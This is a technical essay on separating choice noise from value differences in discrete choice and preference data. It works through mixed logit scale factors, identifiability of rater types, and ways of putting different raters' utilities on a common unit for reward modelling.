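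Fiebig and colleagues fitted the models to ten choice experiments on medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. Each person made between 4 and 32 choices. A model with a personal scale factor had the best Bayesian information criterion in all ten datasets. In seven, this was the full generalised model, and in the other three it was a model in which people differ only in consistency and in their general liking for particular options. A model with a scale factor had the best Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters less heavily, in eight datasets.

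Adding a scale factor could improve fit only slightly once tastes were allowed to vary. In one experiment, which asked Ashkenazi Jews about genetic tests for Tay-Sachs disease and cystic fibrosis, the log-likelihood (higher is better) rose from −3,717 with identical weights for everyone to −2,500 with mixed logit. Adding the scale factor to mixed logit raised it by only 20 more, though this took just two extra parameters. The estimates implied that weights were 57% above the average for a person at the 90th percentile of consistency and 46% below it for a person at the 10th.

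In one of the pizza experiments, 24 of the 328 participants chose the pizza with fresher ingredients every time, 27 chose the cheaper one every time, and others seemed to choose almost at random. The generalised model's improvement came from fitting both extremes better than mixed logit did. When Fiebig and colleagues simulated one firm switching to fresh ingredients and charging $4 more, the generalised model predicted that 8% of customers would almost certainly choose that firm and 5% would almost certainly avoid it. Mixed logit with normally distributed tastes predicted almost nobody in either group.

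Tests on simulated data also checked whether the criteria could detect a scale factor. The Bayesian criterion was right in 68 of 80 cases and wrongly reported a scale factor in only 5. But all the simulated tastes were normally distributed, so the tests didn't include people who shared one error scale and had tastes with some other distribution. That case matters most for interpreting the ten experiments.

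### Why a better fit doesn't reveal error

In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (2012), Hess and Rose argue that the scale factor improves the fit because it makes the distribution of weights more flexible. Multiplying a normal variable by a lognormal one gives a skewed distribution with long tails, which can fit people who always pick the cheaper pizza, whether they are unusually consistent or care a great deal about price.

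Hess and Rose demonstrate this with a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. They fitted models with and without a personal scale factor, using several distributions for the weights on time and cost.

| Distribution of the weights before any scale factor | Log-likelihood without scale factor | Log-likelihood with scale factor | Gain |
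|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | −9,663.6 | −9,367.5 | 296.1 |
| Normal, correlated | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 | 306.7 |
| Lognormal, independent | −9,462.8 | −9,326.5 | 136.4 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 | 2.8 |

With correlated normal weights, adding a scale factor improves the fit by 307 for one extra parameter, which would usually count as overwhelming evidence that people differ in consistency. The gain almost disappears with correlated lognormal weights, and the lognormal model without a scale factor fits better than the normal model with one, despite having one fewer parameter. The normal distribution was a poor choice here anyway, because its estimates without a scale factor imply that about 37% of travellers would prefer a longer journey.

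The gain disappears because the product of two lognormal variables is itself lognormal. Take logarithms, and write v for the variance of log consistency. Then

variance of log time weight = variance from tastes + v

variance of log cost weight = variance from tastes + v

covariance of the two = covariance from tastes + v

The choices determine the three quantities on the left, but the right-hand side has four unknowns: two taste variances, one taste covariance and v. Suppose both variances on the left are 1 and the covariance is 0.5. Differences in consistency could account for none of the variance if people who care more about time also tend to care more about cost, half if the two tastes are unrelated, or three-quarters if the tastes are perfectly opposed. The choices would be the same in all three cases.

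In the Danish estimates, the scale factor accounts for about 95% of the variance in the log time weight if the analyst assumes that lognormal tastes for time and cost are independent, but less than 1% if the analyst allows them to be correlated. The two models fit almost equally well.

Assuming that people differ only in error can also distort the estimated values. In the simplest model, with identical weights for everyone, an hour of travel time was worth 37.91 Danish kroner. Adding a scale factor while keeping relative values identical reduced this to 8.65 kroner. The second model fit the data far better, so an analyst who relied on fit would have accepted the lower figure. Methods that estimate each rater's consistency by assuming that all raters share the same utilities run the same risk.

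### When two weights rise together

Hess and Train illustrate the same problem with incentives for buying energy-efficient appliances. Some customers respond strongly to both rebates and cheap loans, which makes the weights on the two incentives positively correlated. Others dislike borrowing and want only the rebates, which lowers the correlation. Differences in how consistently customers choose raise it, because someone whose choices depend little on factors outside the survey will have large weights on both incentives.

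A mixed logit with correlated weights already allows for differences in consistency, because they contribute to the estimated correlations between weights. But it doesn't separate them from differences in values. If an estimated correlation is 0.3, the analyst can't tell how much of it comes from each.

The generalised model usually assumes that tastes for different attributes are independent. With ten attributes, an unrestricted mixed logit has 45 correlations, which the generalised model replaces with a single parameter for the spread of consistency. This parameter is the model's only way to produce a correlation, so even if everyone had the same error scale and the 0.3 correlation came entirely from tastes, the fitted model would still show differences in consistency. Similarly, some raters may care about both accuracy and clear sources because they want answers they can trust. A model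 that attributes all correlation to error would classify them as careful, and raters who care less about both as sloppy.

The error interpretation has some support when many weights rise together. Feit (2009) points out in an unpublished draft, *Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, that if tastes are independent of each other and of consistency, differences in consistency make the covariance between two weights proportional to the product of their averages. The weights of attributes that everyone values should therefore move together strongly, and a weight that averages zero shouldn't move with the others at all. It would be surprising if differences in taste alone happened to match this pattern across ten attributes.

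An analyst can test for the pattern by comparing the generalised model with an unrestricted mixed logit that has the same distribution for each separate weight. Passing the test is weak evidence because, as Hess and Train note, the data may be too sparse to reveal other correlations. They also describe work by Keane and Wasi on ten datasets, in which the best-fitting restrictions on the correlations varied from one dataset to another.

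Sorting people into a few types does not separate differences in error from differences in values. A latent class model is a mixed logit in which the population consists of a small number of types, each with its own weights. Some versions add classes that differ only in consistency, and Davis and colleagues write in a working paper that these classes separate differences in preference from differences in error. Hess and Train disagree, because the added scale parameter absorbs any correlation between weights within a type, whatever causes it. Their argument is stronger, since someone who cares twice as much about everything and someone with half the error scale choose with the same probabilities.

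### The choice of baseline group

Even when two groups share the same relative values, an analyst has to decide which group's consistency to set to 1. In *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, Davis, Burton and Kragt (2019) use two choice experiments to show that this arbitrary decision changes the reported parameters. Their earlier working paper explains the procedure with a survey of 318 people about compensating for damage to marine wildlife. They put the 68 people who seemed to have made their choices at random in one group and the other 250 in another, fitted one set of weights to both groups with a scale factor between them, and then repeated the fit with the other group as the baseline.

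Suppose the estimated weight on protecting a bird species is 1.0 in the consistent group, with a standard error of 0.1. The other group's consistency is estimated at 0.1 times the consistent group's, also with a standard error of 0.1. If the analyst uses the consistent group as the baseline, the reported weight is 1.0, ten standard errors from zero. If the analyst uses the other group, the reported weight is 0.1, only about one standard error from zero. Both reports describe the same fit, but a reader would conclude from the first that people care about the species and from the second that there is no good evidence that they do.

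Uncertainty about the scale factor causes most of this difference. If the scale factor's standard error were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the weight in the second report would be about seven standard errors from zero. Davis and colleagues likewise find that the precision of the scale factor matters more than its size.

Ratios of weights don't depend on the baseline. In *Interpretation issues in heteroscedastic conditional logit models*, Burton, Davis and Kragt therefore recommend estimating willingness to pay directly. But they question whether an analyst should infer that everyone has the same willingness to pay when some people's error variance is high.

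Hess and Train show that measuring each person's utility in dollars also puts their error scale in dollars. But this separates error from values only if a dollar is worth the same to everyone.

### Risk aversion and additive errors

Hess and Rose mention that differences in error can be told apart from differences in taste if a taste parameter enters utility non-linearly, instead of multiplying an attribute. Risk aversion is an example. Suppose a person chooses between $4 for certain and an even chance of $9 or $1. They value x dollars at x^(1−r)/(1−r), or ln x when r = 1, where a higher r means more risk aversion. Someone with r = 0.5 is indifferent between the two options, whatever their error scale. By varying the certain amount, a researcher can find the amount at which the person chooses each option half the time, which reveals r. How sharply the choice frequencies change around that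 amount then indicates the error scale.

This approach has a trap, which Apesteguia and Ballester, in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, describe. If the researcher adds an error with a fixed spread to this utility, more risk-averse people can appear more willing to gamble. With an error scale of 1, the model gives these frequencies for the gamble above:

| Risk aversion r | Utility of the gamble minus utility of $4 | Frequency of choosing the gamble |
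|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −0.29 | 43% |
| 2 | −0.31 | 42% |
| 3 | −0.22 | 45% |
| 10 | −0.06 | 49% |

Someone with r = 10 is far more averse to risk than someone with r = 2, but the model predicts that they will gamble more often, because the formula shrinks the utility differences as r grows while the spread of the error stays the same. Two values of r can also predict the same frequency. Both r = 3 and r = 0.8 fit a frequency of 45%, so a researcher with data on only this choice could not tell which was right.

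Apesteguia and Ballester prove that random parameter models avoid the problem. In these models, a person's risk aversion, r, varies between choices, and the person chooses whichever option is better at that moment. In the example, they take the gamble whenever r is below 0.5. If r varies normally with a standard deviation of 0.5, a person gambles 84% of the time when their average r is 0 and 16% of the time when it is 1, and the frequency keeps falling as the average rises. Researchers who make different assumptions about error can therefore rank the same people differently by risk aversion.

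### What extra data can separate

Many choices by the same rater help most to estimate relative values. Fiebig and colleagues report that with only one choice per person, the likelihood is extremely flat, so very different distributions of tastes fit the data almost equally well. The choices also need to involve several attributes. Feit notes that with one attribute, a difference in consistency looks exactly like a difference in taste, since there is no ratio to compare. She found that the generalised model needs more people, and more choices from each, than commercial market research usually collects.

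A developer can measure how often raters contradict themselves by asking them the same question more than once. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows exactly what this adds. If two answers each get half the choices overall, several different populations could have produced that split.

| Population | Two different raters disagree | A rater contradicts their own earlier choice |
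|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks each answer half the time | 50% | 50% |
| Half pick the first answer 90% of the time, and half pick the second 90% of the time | 50% | 18% |
| Half always pick the first answer, and half always pick the second | 50% | 0% |

If raters made each choice only once and anonymously, these populations would look identical. The gap between the two rates of disagreement measures lasting differences between raters. If a choice of the first answer is coded as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, the gap equals half the variance across raters of their long-run averages. In the middle row the averages are 0.8 and −0.8, so the variance is 0.64 and the gap is 32 percentage points.

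But a lasting difference between raters needn't be a difference in values. In the earlier example, hasty and careful raters chose the better of two answers 73% and 95% of the time, although both valued it equally. In an even mixture of these types, two different raters would disagree 26.6% of the time, while a single rater asked twice would contradict themselves 24.2% of the time. This gap arises even though everyone has the same values. Asking each rater the same question several times would help, because greater noise can only bring a rater's frequency closer to 50%. A rater who consistently favours the other answer must have different values or a bias, such as a habit of picking the answer on the left.

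Saravanan and colleagues assume that raters answer the repeated question independently. If raters remember their first choice and stick to it, the developer will mistake noise for lasting disagreement. An even split can also arise when raters have no preference but the interface makes them choose. Repeating the question isn't enough to show how common this is, but letting raters abstain is. The paper's tests all use simulated data that fit its assumptions.

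Another approach is to record things that should affect a person's error but not their values. In a survey about computers, Feit let consistency depend on personal characteristics. Self-described experts at choosing computers were more consistent, and older people were less so. This is plausible, but the experts may also care more about every feature, which would increase all their weights in the same way. Hess and Train raise this objection to similar studies, because a characteristic's estimated effect on consistency also captures any related differences in taste.

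Fatigue is easier to distinguish from a change in values because a developer can compare each rater with themselves. If a rater's weights on accuracy, friendliness and length all fall by 30% between the first and last half-hour of a session, tiredness is a much more likely explanation than a sudden loss of interest in all three. This comparison still doesn't show whether one rater's error scale is larger than another's when both are fresh. Hess and Rose also suggest using separate measurements to estimate consistency, as in a study that combined people's choices with information about how engaged they were in the survey.

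### Why anonymous comparisons hide types of rater

Reward modelling datasets often have none of this information. A developer may have only one choice per pair and no record of who made it. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator (a broad class of estimators that includes maximum likelihood) can recover the variance of raters' utility gaps from such data.

Suppose two populations of raters rank three answers, A, B and C, without making errors. In the first, half the raters rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In the second, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so even an unlimited number of anonymous pairwise comparisons can't tell them apart. Full rankings from each rater can, because B is always in the middle in the first population and A is always in the middle in the second.

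A ranking helps because it links several comparisons to one person. Two ordinary comparisons would also be enough here if the developer knew the same rater made them. Anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the population with B in the middle, but prefers C to B in the population with A in the middle.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state the general result that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of rater and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers. They credit this result to Qin and colleagues, while Saravanan and colleagues credit a 2025 paper by Chidambaram and colleagues with showing that binary feedback generally can't identify these types.

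Three answers are a minimum and may not be enough once raters make errors. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating each one as a series of choices. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that complete rankings can identify a mixture of two types when there are at least four options, but not when there are three. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) shows that incomplete rankings can identify fewer types as they get shorter.

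*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that the average preference of an anonymous pool of raters can be estimated without identifying rater types if response times are used along with choices. Choices alone are not enough. The result assumes the drift-diffusion model with the same barrier (level of caution) for every rater, so it does not cover pools whose raters differ in caution.

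## Can one person's utility unit be compared with another's?

Suppose two raters have compared answers A and B so often that a developer knows their choice probabilities exactly. The raters disagree about which answer is better, and rater 2's choices are much noisier than rater 1's.

| | Utility gap in favour of A | Error scale | Gap in error scales | Frequency of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
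| Rater 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 | 73% |
| Rater 2 | −2 | 4 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Sum | −1 | | +0.5 | |

B has the higher total if we add up the raters' utilities, but A has the higher total if we first divide each rater's utility gap by that rater's error scale. We can infer only these divided gaps from the choices. Rater 2 chooses A 38% of the time, and so would someone who loses 0.5 from A and has an error scale of 1. If that person replaced rater 2, A would also have the higher total utility. In general, rater 2's choices fit a loss of 0.5 × s for any error scale s, and B has the higher total utility whenever s is above 2.

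Comparisons of other answers would have the same limitation. Methods that estimate raters' relative consistency would not help either, because they assume that raters share the same utilities, and these two don't.

Researchers who study disagreement among raters usually avoid the question by assuming an answer. Dong and colleagues, like Aouad and colleagues, give every rater the same error scale. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews results on lost average utility that depend on the same assumption. For the two raters above, this assumption would favour A.

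### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

Aouad and colleagues justify average utility as a target by citing a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person ranks gambles by expected utility and that society does too. It also assumes a Pareto condition, which in its simplest form requires society to be indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, which *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) writes as

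w(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + a_N u_N(x) + b

The Pareto condition means that social utility can depend only on individual utilities, because two options that give everyone the same utility must be equally good for society. If a coin toss decides between A and B, each person's expected utility is the average of their utilities for A and B, and social utility must likewise be the average of its values for A and B. This holds for every pair of options, so social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant.

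*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's theorem does not identify the weights. If rater 1's weight is 1, A wins whenever rater 2's weight is below one half, and the theorem allows weights both above and below one half. Requiring equal weights doesn't determine the winner, because equal weights on utility gaps measured in units of each rater's error scale are unequal weights on the original utilities (1 for rater 1 and a quarter for rater 2).

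Karni and Weymark (2024) explain that a stronger Pareto condition allows positive weights, and that the weights are unique if people's utilities can vary independently. But they are unique only for a given social preference and a chosen utility function for each person, so we would already need to know what society prefers. Karni and Weymark also describe Amartya Sen's objection that expected utility theory restricts only how a person ranks gambles and so gives no way to compare one person's gain with another's loss.

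Some economists have doubted that there is anything to compare. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) quotes Kenneth Arrow's claim from 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". On that view, rater 2's loss of 2 is neither larger nor smaller than rater 1's gain of 1 until somebody specifies a unit. On the opposite view, one is larger, but we can't tell which from the choices. Either way, a developer who wants to add up utilities has to get the unit from something other than the choices.

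*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) suggests averaging people's choice probabilities instead, which gives 55% for A with the two raters. Averaging avoids choosing a utility unit but, like a pooled fit, barely distinguishes a rater who loses 50 error scales from one who loses 5.

### What would count as a common unit

In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that comparing two people's utilities seems to require an "outside thing" that both people can measure. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, turn this into a definition. A common unit is some change to the world that raises everyone's utility at the same rate:

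uᵢ(x plus t units of the change) = uᵢ(x) + t for every person i

Extra money fits this definition if everyone's utility is their money plus the value of everything else. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who has a common unit, treats everyone alike and accepts Arrow's other conditions must rank options by the sum of utilities. If no change would benefit everybody, there is no common unit. More often, several changes qualify, and the planner's ranking can depend on which one the planner picks. Caradonna and Raines claim only that a planner could consistently treat the resulting numbers as amounts of the same thing, not that the numbers measure what people feel.

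For the next table, suppose each rater's utilities across all the answers have a standard deviation of 2. A dollar is worth 0.1 to rater 1 and 0.5 to rater 2, who is poorer. Replacing a false answer with a true one is worth 4 to rater 1 and 5 to rater 2.

| Unit that counts equally for everyone | Rater 1's gain from A | Rater 2's loss from A | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just-noticeable difference | 0.91 | 0.46 | A |
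| The rater's own standard deviation | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| One dollar | 10 | 4 | A |
| Replacing a false answer with a true one | 0.25 | 0.4 | B |

### Just-noticeable differences

A just-noticeable difference is the smallest difference that a person detects with some fixed probability, usually 75%. *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) traces its use as a common unit to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable."

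If a just-noticeable difference is the utility gap at which a person picks the better option 75% of the time, then under Bradley-Terry it equals ln 3, or 1.10, error scales. That is a utility gap of 1.10 for rater 1 and 4.39 for rater 2. A 60% threshold would reduce it to 0.41 error scales but leave the ratio between the two raters unchanged. Counting just-noticeable differences is therefore equivalent to counting error scales, and researchers who give every rater an error scale of one have in effect adopted Edgeworth's rule.

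Argenziano and Gilboa derive the rule from a condition on what society prefers. They use a model by Luce in which a person prefers x to y only if the utility gap exceeds a threshold δ. Someone may be unable to tell coffee with no sugar from coffee with one grain, or one grain from two, yet prefer two spoonfuls to none. Society also has a threshold, δ₀. Their condition, Consistency, is that when only one person's goods change, society should prefer the change if and only if that person does.

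Imagine slowly increasing person i's utility while everyone else's goods stay fixed. The person starts to prefer the new situation when the increase passes δᵢ, and society must start to prefer it at exactly the same moment, when social utility has risen by δ₀. One just-noticeable difference for anyone therefore adds δ₀ to social utility, regardless of how well off the others are, so

social utility = c + sum over people of (δ₀/δᵢ) × uᵢ

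This holds exactly for situations that differ by whole numbers of just-noticeable differences. Extending it to fractional differences requires additional axioms and a series of finer thresholds.

The controversial part of Consistency requires society to ignore any change the affected person can't detect. If society gave rater 1 double weight, it would react to changes half the size of the smallest one rater 1 can detect. Without this requirement, society could give person i any weight of at least 1/δᵢ (in units of δ₀), so the weights would no longer be determined.

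The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had derived the same rule in 1975 from a majority condition, which says that x should be better for society than y if at least half the people prefer x and nobody prefers y. Suppose a change gives one person slightly more than one just-noticeable difference and takes slightly less than one from another. The first person prefers the change and the second doesn't notice the loss, so the change should be better for society. A just-noticeable difference must therefore count for at least as much when the first person gains it as when the second loses it. Swapping the two people gives the reverse, so it must count equally for both.

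Argenziano and Gilboa object that this condition allows society to take things from people as long as they don't notice, which feels like deception. Ng replies that Argenziano and Gilboa also add up just-noticeable differences, which justifies the same transfers. He also points out that Consistency assumes people care only about their own private goods. This matters for reward modelling because a single model has one policy for everybody, so a developer can't improve its answers for rater 1 without changing rater 2's. Ng suggests holding other people's utilities fixed instead of their goods. This extends the result, but choices about private goods then no longer provide all the information it needs.

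A more serious objection is that people who discriminate more finely get more influence. Argenziano and Gilboa give the example of dividing a fine wine and an ordinary one between a connoisseur and a novice. The connoisseur notices many differences between the wines and the novice hardly any, so the rule gives the connoisseur the fine wine. They reply with a two-period model in which drinking good wine now makes a person more sensitive to it later, so giving the novice some can be worthwhile, but only if the novice is able to learn.

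The rule is most appealing when people notice small differences because those differences matter more to them. Argenziano and Gilboa mention a disabled driver who notices every extra 100 metres from a parking space. But a rater can also notice smaller differences because they are well rested. Suppose rater 2 sleeps well and their error scale falls from 4 to 1. Their values haven't changed, but the loss from A rises from 0.5 error scales to 2, so the rule now ranks B above A. A night's sleep doesn't seem like a good reason to change which answer is better for the two raters together.

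### Equal spread

Dividing each rater's utilities by their standard deviation avoids this problem, because the error scale cancels:

(u / s) / (standard deviation of u / s) = u / (standard deviation of u)

A developer can therefore calculate the result from choices alone. A tired rater has the same weight as a rested one if there is enough data to estimate both accurately. Developers already use the same calculation to combine automated scores. *DARC* (2026) subtracts each reward model's mean score for a prompt and divides by its standard deviation, because different reward models can have different zeros and units.

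Applied to people, this assumes that everyone cares equally overall. A rater who finds nearly all the answers acceptable gets as much influence as one who cares a lot about the differences. The weights also depend on which answers the developer includes. If the developer adds medical questions on which rater 1 has strong views, and this raises rater 1's standard deviation from 2 to 5, rater 1's gain from A falls from 0.5 to 0.2, even though neither rater has changed their mind about A or B.

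Whitfill and Slocum justify rescaling each rater's payments in this way with a theorem that multiplying all rewards by the same constant makes no difference. The theorem doesn't cover using a different constant for each rater, which can reverse the result. For example, if one rater gains $10 and another loses $4, the total is a gain. But if their standard deviations are $20 and $4, dividing by them gives a gain of 0.5 and a loss of 1, so the total becomes a loss.

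Relative utilitarianism equalises the range instead, giving each person's worst option a value of 0 and their best a value of 1. Caradonna and Raines show that for gambles over sums of money, this also amounts to choosing a common unit, which is moving a fixed amount of probability from the lowest prize to the highest. Because the range depends on only two options, a single extreme answer could change a rater's influence on all the other options.

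Even small differences in how an analyst puts people's utilities on a common scale can affect the result. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales each stakeholder's weights so that their squares sum to one, then averages the weights across stakeholders. It notes that the weights could be scaled to sum to one instead. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about urgency, and another cares equally about urgency and expected survival. Urgency's average weight is then about 2.4 times that of survival under the first scaling, and 3 times under the second.

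| Scaling | Average weight on urgency | Average weight on survival |
|---|---|---|
| Squares of the weights sum to one | 0.854 | 0.354 |
| Weights sum to one | 0.750 | 0.250 |

If one patient scores 1 point lower than another on urgency but 2.7 points higher on survival, that patient would rank higher under the first scaling and lower under the second.

### Money

Whitfill and Slocum argue that money is a natural way to calibrate utility across raters, but this works only if a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Ng notes that a dollar is worth much more to a poor person. In the example, each dollar is worth five times as much to rater 2 as to rater 1, so rater 2's loss is less than half of rater 1's gain when measured in dollars, even though it is twice as large in utility.

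Caradonna and Raines show how much this can matter with an example from taxation. Three households buy two goods, and the government can raise the same revenue by taxing either one. The third household has twice as much money as each of the others and spends 80% of it on the first good.

| Tax | Total loss, counting equal percentage changes in consumption equally | Total loss in money |
|---|---|---|
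| On the first good | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| On the second good | 0.88 | 1.31 |

Taxing the first good does less harm if a 1% fall in consumption counts the same for every household. If the government adds up money values instead, taxing the second good does less harm, mainly because the richer household's losses then count for more. Caradonna and Raines also prove that these money values have no common unit in their sense, although all three use the same reference prices.

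Ng nevertheless defends counting a dollar equally for everyone when a government decides on specific projects. Suppose a project costs the poor $5 million and benefits the rich by $8 million. If the government approves it, taxes the rich an extra $7 million and gives the poor an extra $6 million, both groups end up $1 million better off, even though $1 million is lost in the transfer. He argues that redistributing through general taxation wastes less than distorting each separate decision. This argument depends on the government actually redistributing, and an AI developer cannot tax the users who gain from a model's behaviour to compensate those who lose.

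### Shared anchors

Health economists commonly give being dead a utility of 0 and full health a utility of 1, and place other states between them. If someone is indifferent between ten years with chronic pain and eight years in full health, the painful state has a utility of 0.8, so curing the pain for a year is worth 0.2. For someone who would give up only one of the ten years, the cure is worth 0.1.

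These numbers measure the pain relative to each person's own gap between full health and death. If the second person valued staying alive three times as much as the first, in whatever sense that can be compared, the cure would be worth more to the second person (0.3 against 0.2). Neither person's answers would change, so the anchors don't measure how much people care about staying alive. Using the same anchors for everyone is a decision to count a year of full health equally for each person, which appeals to a public health service because it doesn't favour the rich.

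A developer could do the same by having every rater judge a reference pair, such as a true and a false answer to a factual question. In the example, the log-odds of choosing the true answer are 4 for rater 1 and 1.25 for rater 2. Dividing each rater's log-odds for A over B by that rater's reference value cancels the error scales and gives the values in the table, +0.25 for rater 1 and −0.4 for rater 2. The two thresholds in Fang and colleagues' method, "acceptable" and "good", also serve as shared anchors.

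The result depends on which reference the developer chooses. If the developer used an improvement in friendliness that is worth 1 to rater 1 and 8 to rater 2, the gaps would be +1 and −0.25, and A would win. Raters can't tell the developer which reference is right, because each can measure a reference only against their own other preferences.

Multiplying utilities instead of adding them makes the unit irrelevant to the ranking. The Nash social welfare function does this, measuring each person's utilities from that person's worst option. Suppose rater 1 values A and B at 3 and 2 above the worst answer, and rater 2 values them at 2 and 4. The products are 6 for A and 8 for B, so B wins. Dividing all of rater 2's utilities by 4 divides both products by 4, so B still wins. But the ranking now depends on where each rater's zero is. If the developer adds an answer that rater 2 likes much less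 than the others, rater 2's values for A and B might rise to 10 and 12 while rater 1's stay the same. The products would then be 30 and 24, and A would win.

### When the developer has its own standard

Whitfill and Slocum avoid having to compare utility units between people by interpreting the preferences in their theory as the developer's own. They say explicitly that they aren't combining different people's preferences. Raters' comparisons then serve as measurements of the developer's utility function, which is the only one to recover.

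Researchers treat automated judges in a similar way. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) models each judge's score, after conversion to a common scale, as

score = quality of the answer + the judge's offset for the prompt + error

The offset doesn't affect comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Averaging over many judges reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. If each judge's error has a variance of 1 and a quarter of that variance is common to all judges, averaging 100 judges lowers the standard deviation of the error only to 0.51, compared with 0.10 if the errors were independent. Human raters who all mistake length for quality would cause the same problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* warns that converting scores to ranks isn't enough to justify adding them across judges. Scores without a meaningful spacing have to be calibrated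 against a common target first.

A developer can partly test whether raters are applying the same standard. If they are, and differ only in how noisily they apply it, every rater should choose the better answer more than half the time. Rater 1 chooses A 73% of the time and rater 2 chooses it 38% of the time, so they can't both be applying the same standard without bias. A developer who believes there is a correct answer should then find out which rater is misapplying the standard instead of adding up their utilities. Agreement is weaker evidence, since raters may agree because they share a bias.

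The assumption is most plausible when raters only have to apply a clear rule set by the developer, such as checking whether a program runs or whether a summary contains a false statement. Halpern and colleagues note that treating disagreement as noise has worked well for tasks on which raters largely agree, but that people from different backgrounds and cultures often disagree about what good behaviour is. When raters' values differ, pooling their choices applies an aggregation rule that depends on the sampling, the model of the labels and the loss function, and does not produce a neutral "human preference", according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). For instance, a pooled fit gives less influence to raters who choose decisively.

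A developer also needs to know which case applies before giving consistent raters more weight. If raters are measuring one standard, a consistent rater's choices contain more information about it, so giving those choices more weight makes the estimate more accurate. If raters are reporting what they value, the same weighting gives consistent raters more say over how the model behaves.

Many developers want a model that serves its users well, so their preferences depend on what different users value. We can then apply Harsanyi's theorem with the developer in place of society. If the developer's preferences satisfy its assumptions, they are a weighted sum of the users' utilities, and the developer's decisions imply the weights. Suppose the two raters were the only users, and the developer was indifferent between releasing a model that gives answer A and one that gives answer B. The developer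 would then be counting a unit of rater 1's utility twice as much as a unit of rater 2's. When users disagree, a developer with a single set of preferences still needs an exchange rate between their utilities, and the developer has to choose it.

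## How many repeated choices does a scale need?

If a rater picks the first of two answers seven times out of ten, the estimated log-odds are 0.85, with a standard error of 0.69. The true value could easily be zero or twice the estimate. Choice frequencies can supply a value scale only if a developer can collect enough repeated choices to measure them well.

Suppose a rater picks the first answer with probability p on each of n independent occasions. The observed frequency then has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). Multiplying this by 1/(p(1−p)), the slope of the log-odds at p, gives

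standard error of the log-odds = 1 / √(n p(1−p))

At p = 0.73, a hundred choices give a standard error of 0.23. In penalised training with λ = 1, an error of that size changes the relative probability of two answers by a factor of about 1.25. Lopsided pairs need far more choices to reach the same precision.

| Frequency of choosing the better answer | Log-odds | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.23 |
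|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 82 |
| 0.73 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 0.88 | 2.0 | 187 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 415 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 1,990 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 19,700 |

A developer who bought 50,000 comparisons and used them all for repeats could measure 500 pairs at p = 0.73 or 25 pairs at p = 0.99.

Measuring a large gap takes fewer choices if intermediate answers split it into steps. A gap of 6.9 splits into three steps of 2.3, each with a choice frequency of 91%. The sampling variances of the steps add up, so each step needs about 715 choices, for a total of about 2,150 instead of 19,700. Very small steps would waste choices, because every extra step adds error. The saving depends on log-odds adding up from step to step.

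### Unanimous choices

If all ten choices favour the first answer, the observed odds are 10 to 0 and the estimated log-odds are infinite. This is common when the gap is large. A rater who picks the better answer 95% of the time has a 60% chance of picking it ten times in a row. Such a run sets a lower limit on the log-odds but no upper limit. It would be less than 5% likely if the probability of choosing the first answer were below 0.74, so the log-odds are probably at least 1.05.

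A model with many features can have the same problem. If some set of weights predicts every recorded choice correctly, increasing all those weights in proportion always raises the modelled probability of those choices, so no finite weights fit best. Statisticians call this separation. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, point out that analysts can still get a finite estimate by limiting the weights, penalising large ones or adding a prior. But the size of the estimate then depends mainly on the strength of the limit, penalty or prior.

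Suppose an analyst subtracts (c/2) × gap² from the log-likelihood of each pair, where c sets the strength of the penalty. Also suppose one rater chooses the better answer ten times out of ten in one pair and seven times out of ten in another.

| Penalty c | Estimated gap, ten out of ten | Estimated gap, seven out of ten | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.58 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
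| 0.01 | 5.2 | 0.84 | 6.2 |

The choices are the same in every row, but the ratio between the gaps more than doubles. The penalty therefore affects the spacing as well as the unit, and changing λ later can't undo this.

When there is only one pair, Firth's correction, a standard remedy for separation, amounts to adding half a choice to each side. A single choice then gives a gap of ln(1.5/0.5), or 1.1, ten unanimous choices give 3.0, and a hundred give 5.3. A developer who applied the correction separately to pairs with one label each would get a gap of 1.1 for every pair, whether the answers differed in spelling or in medical safety.

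Reward models avoid this by learning from similar pairs. But a network flexible enough to fit every training label can still lower its loss by doubling all its rewards. The gaps between its rewards then depend on penalties on its weights and on when the developer stops training.

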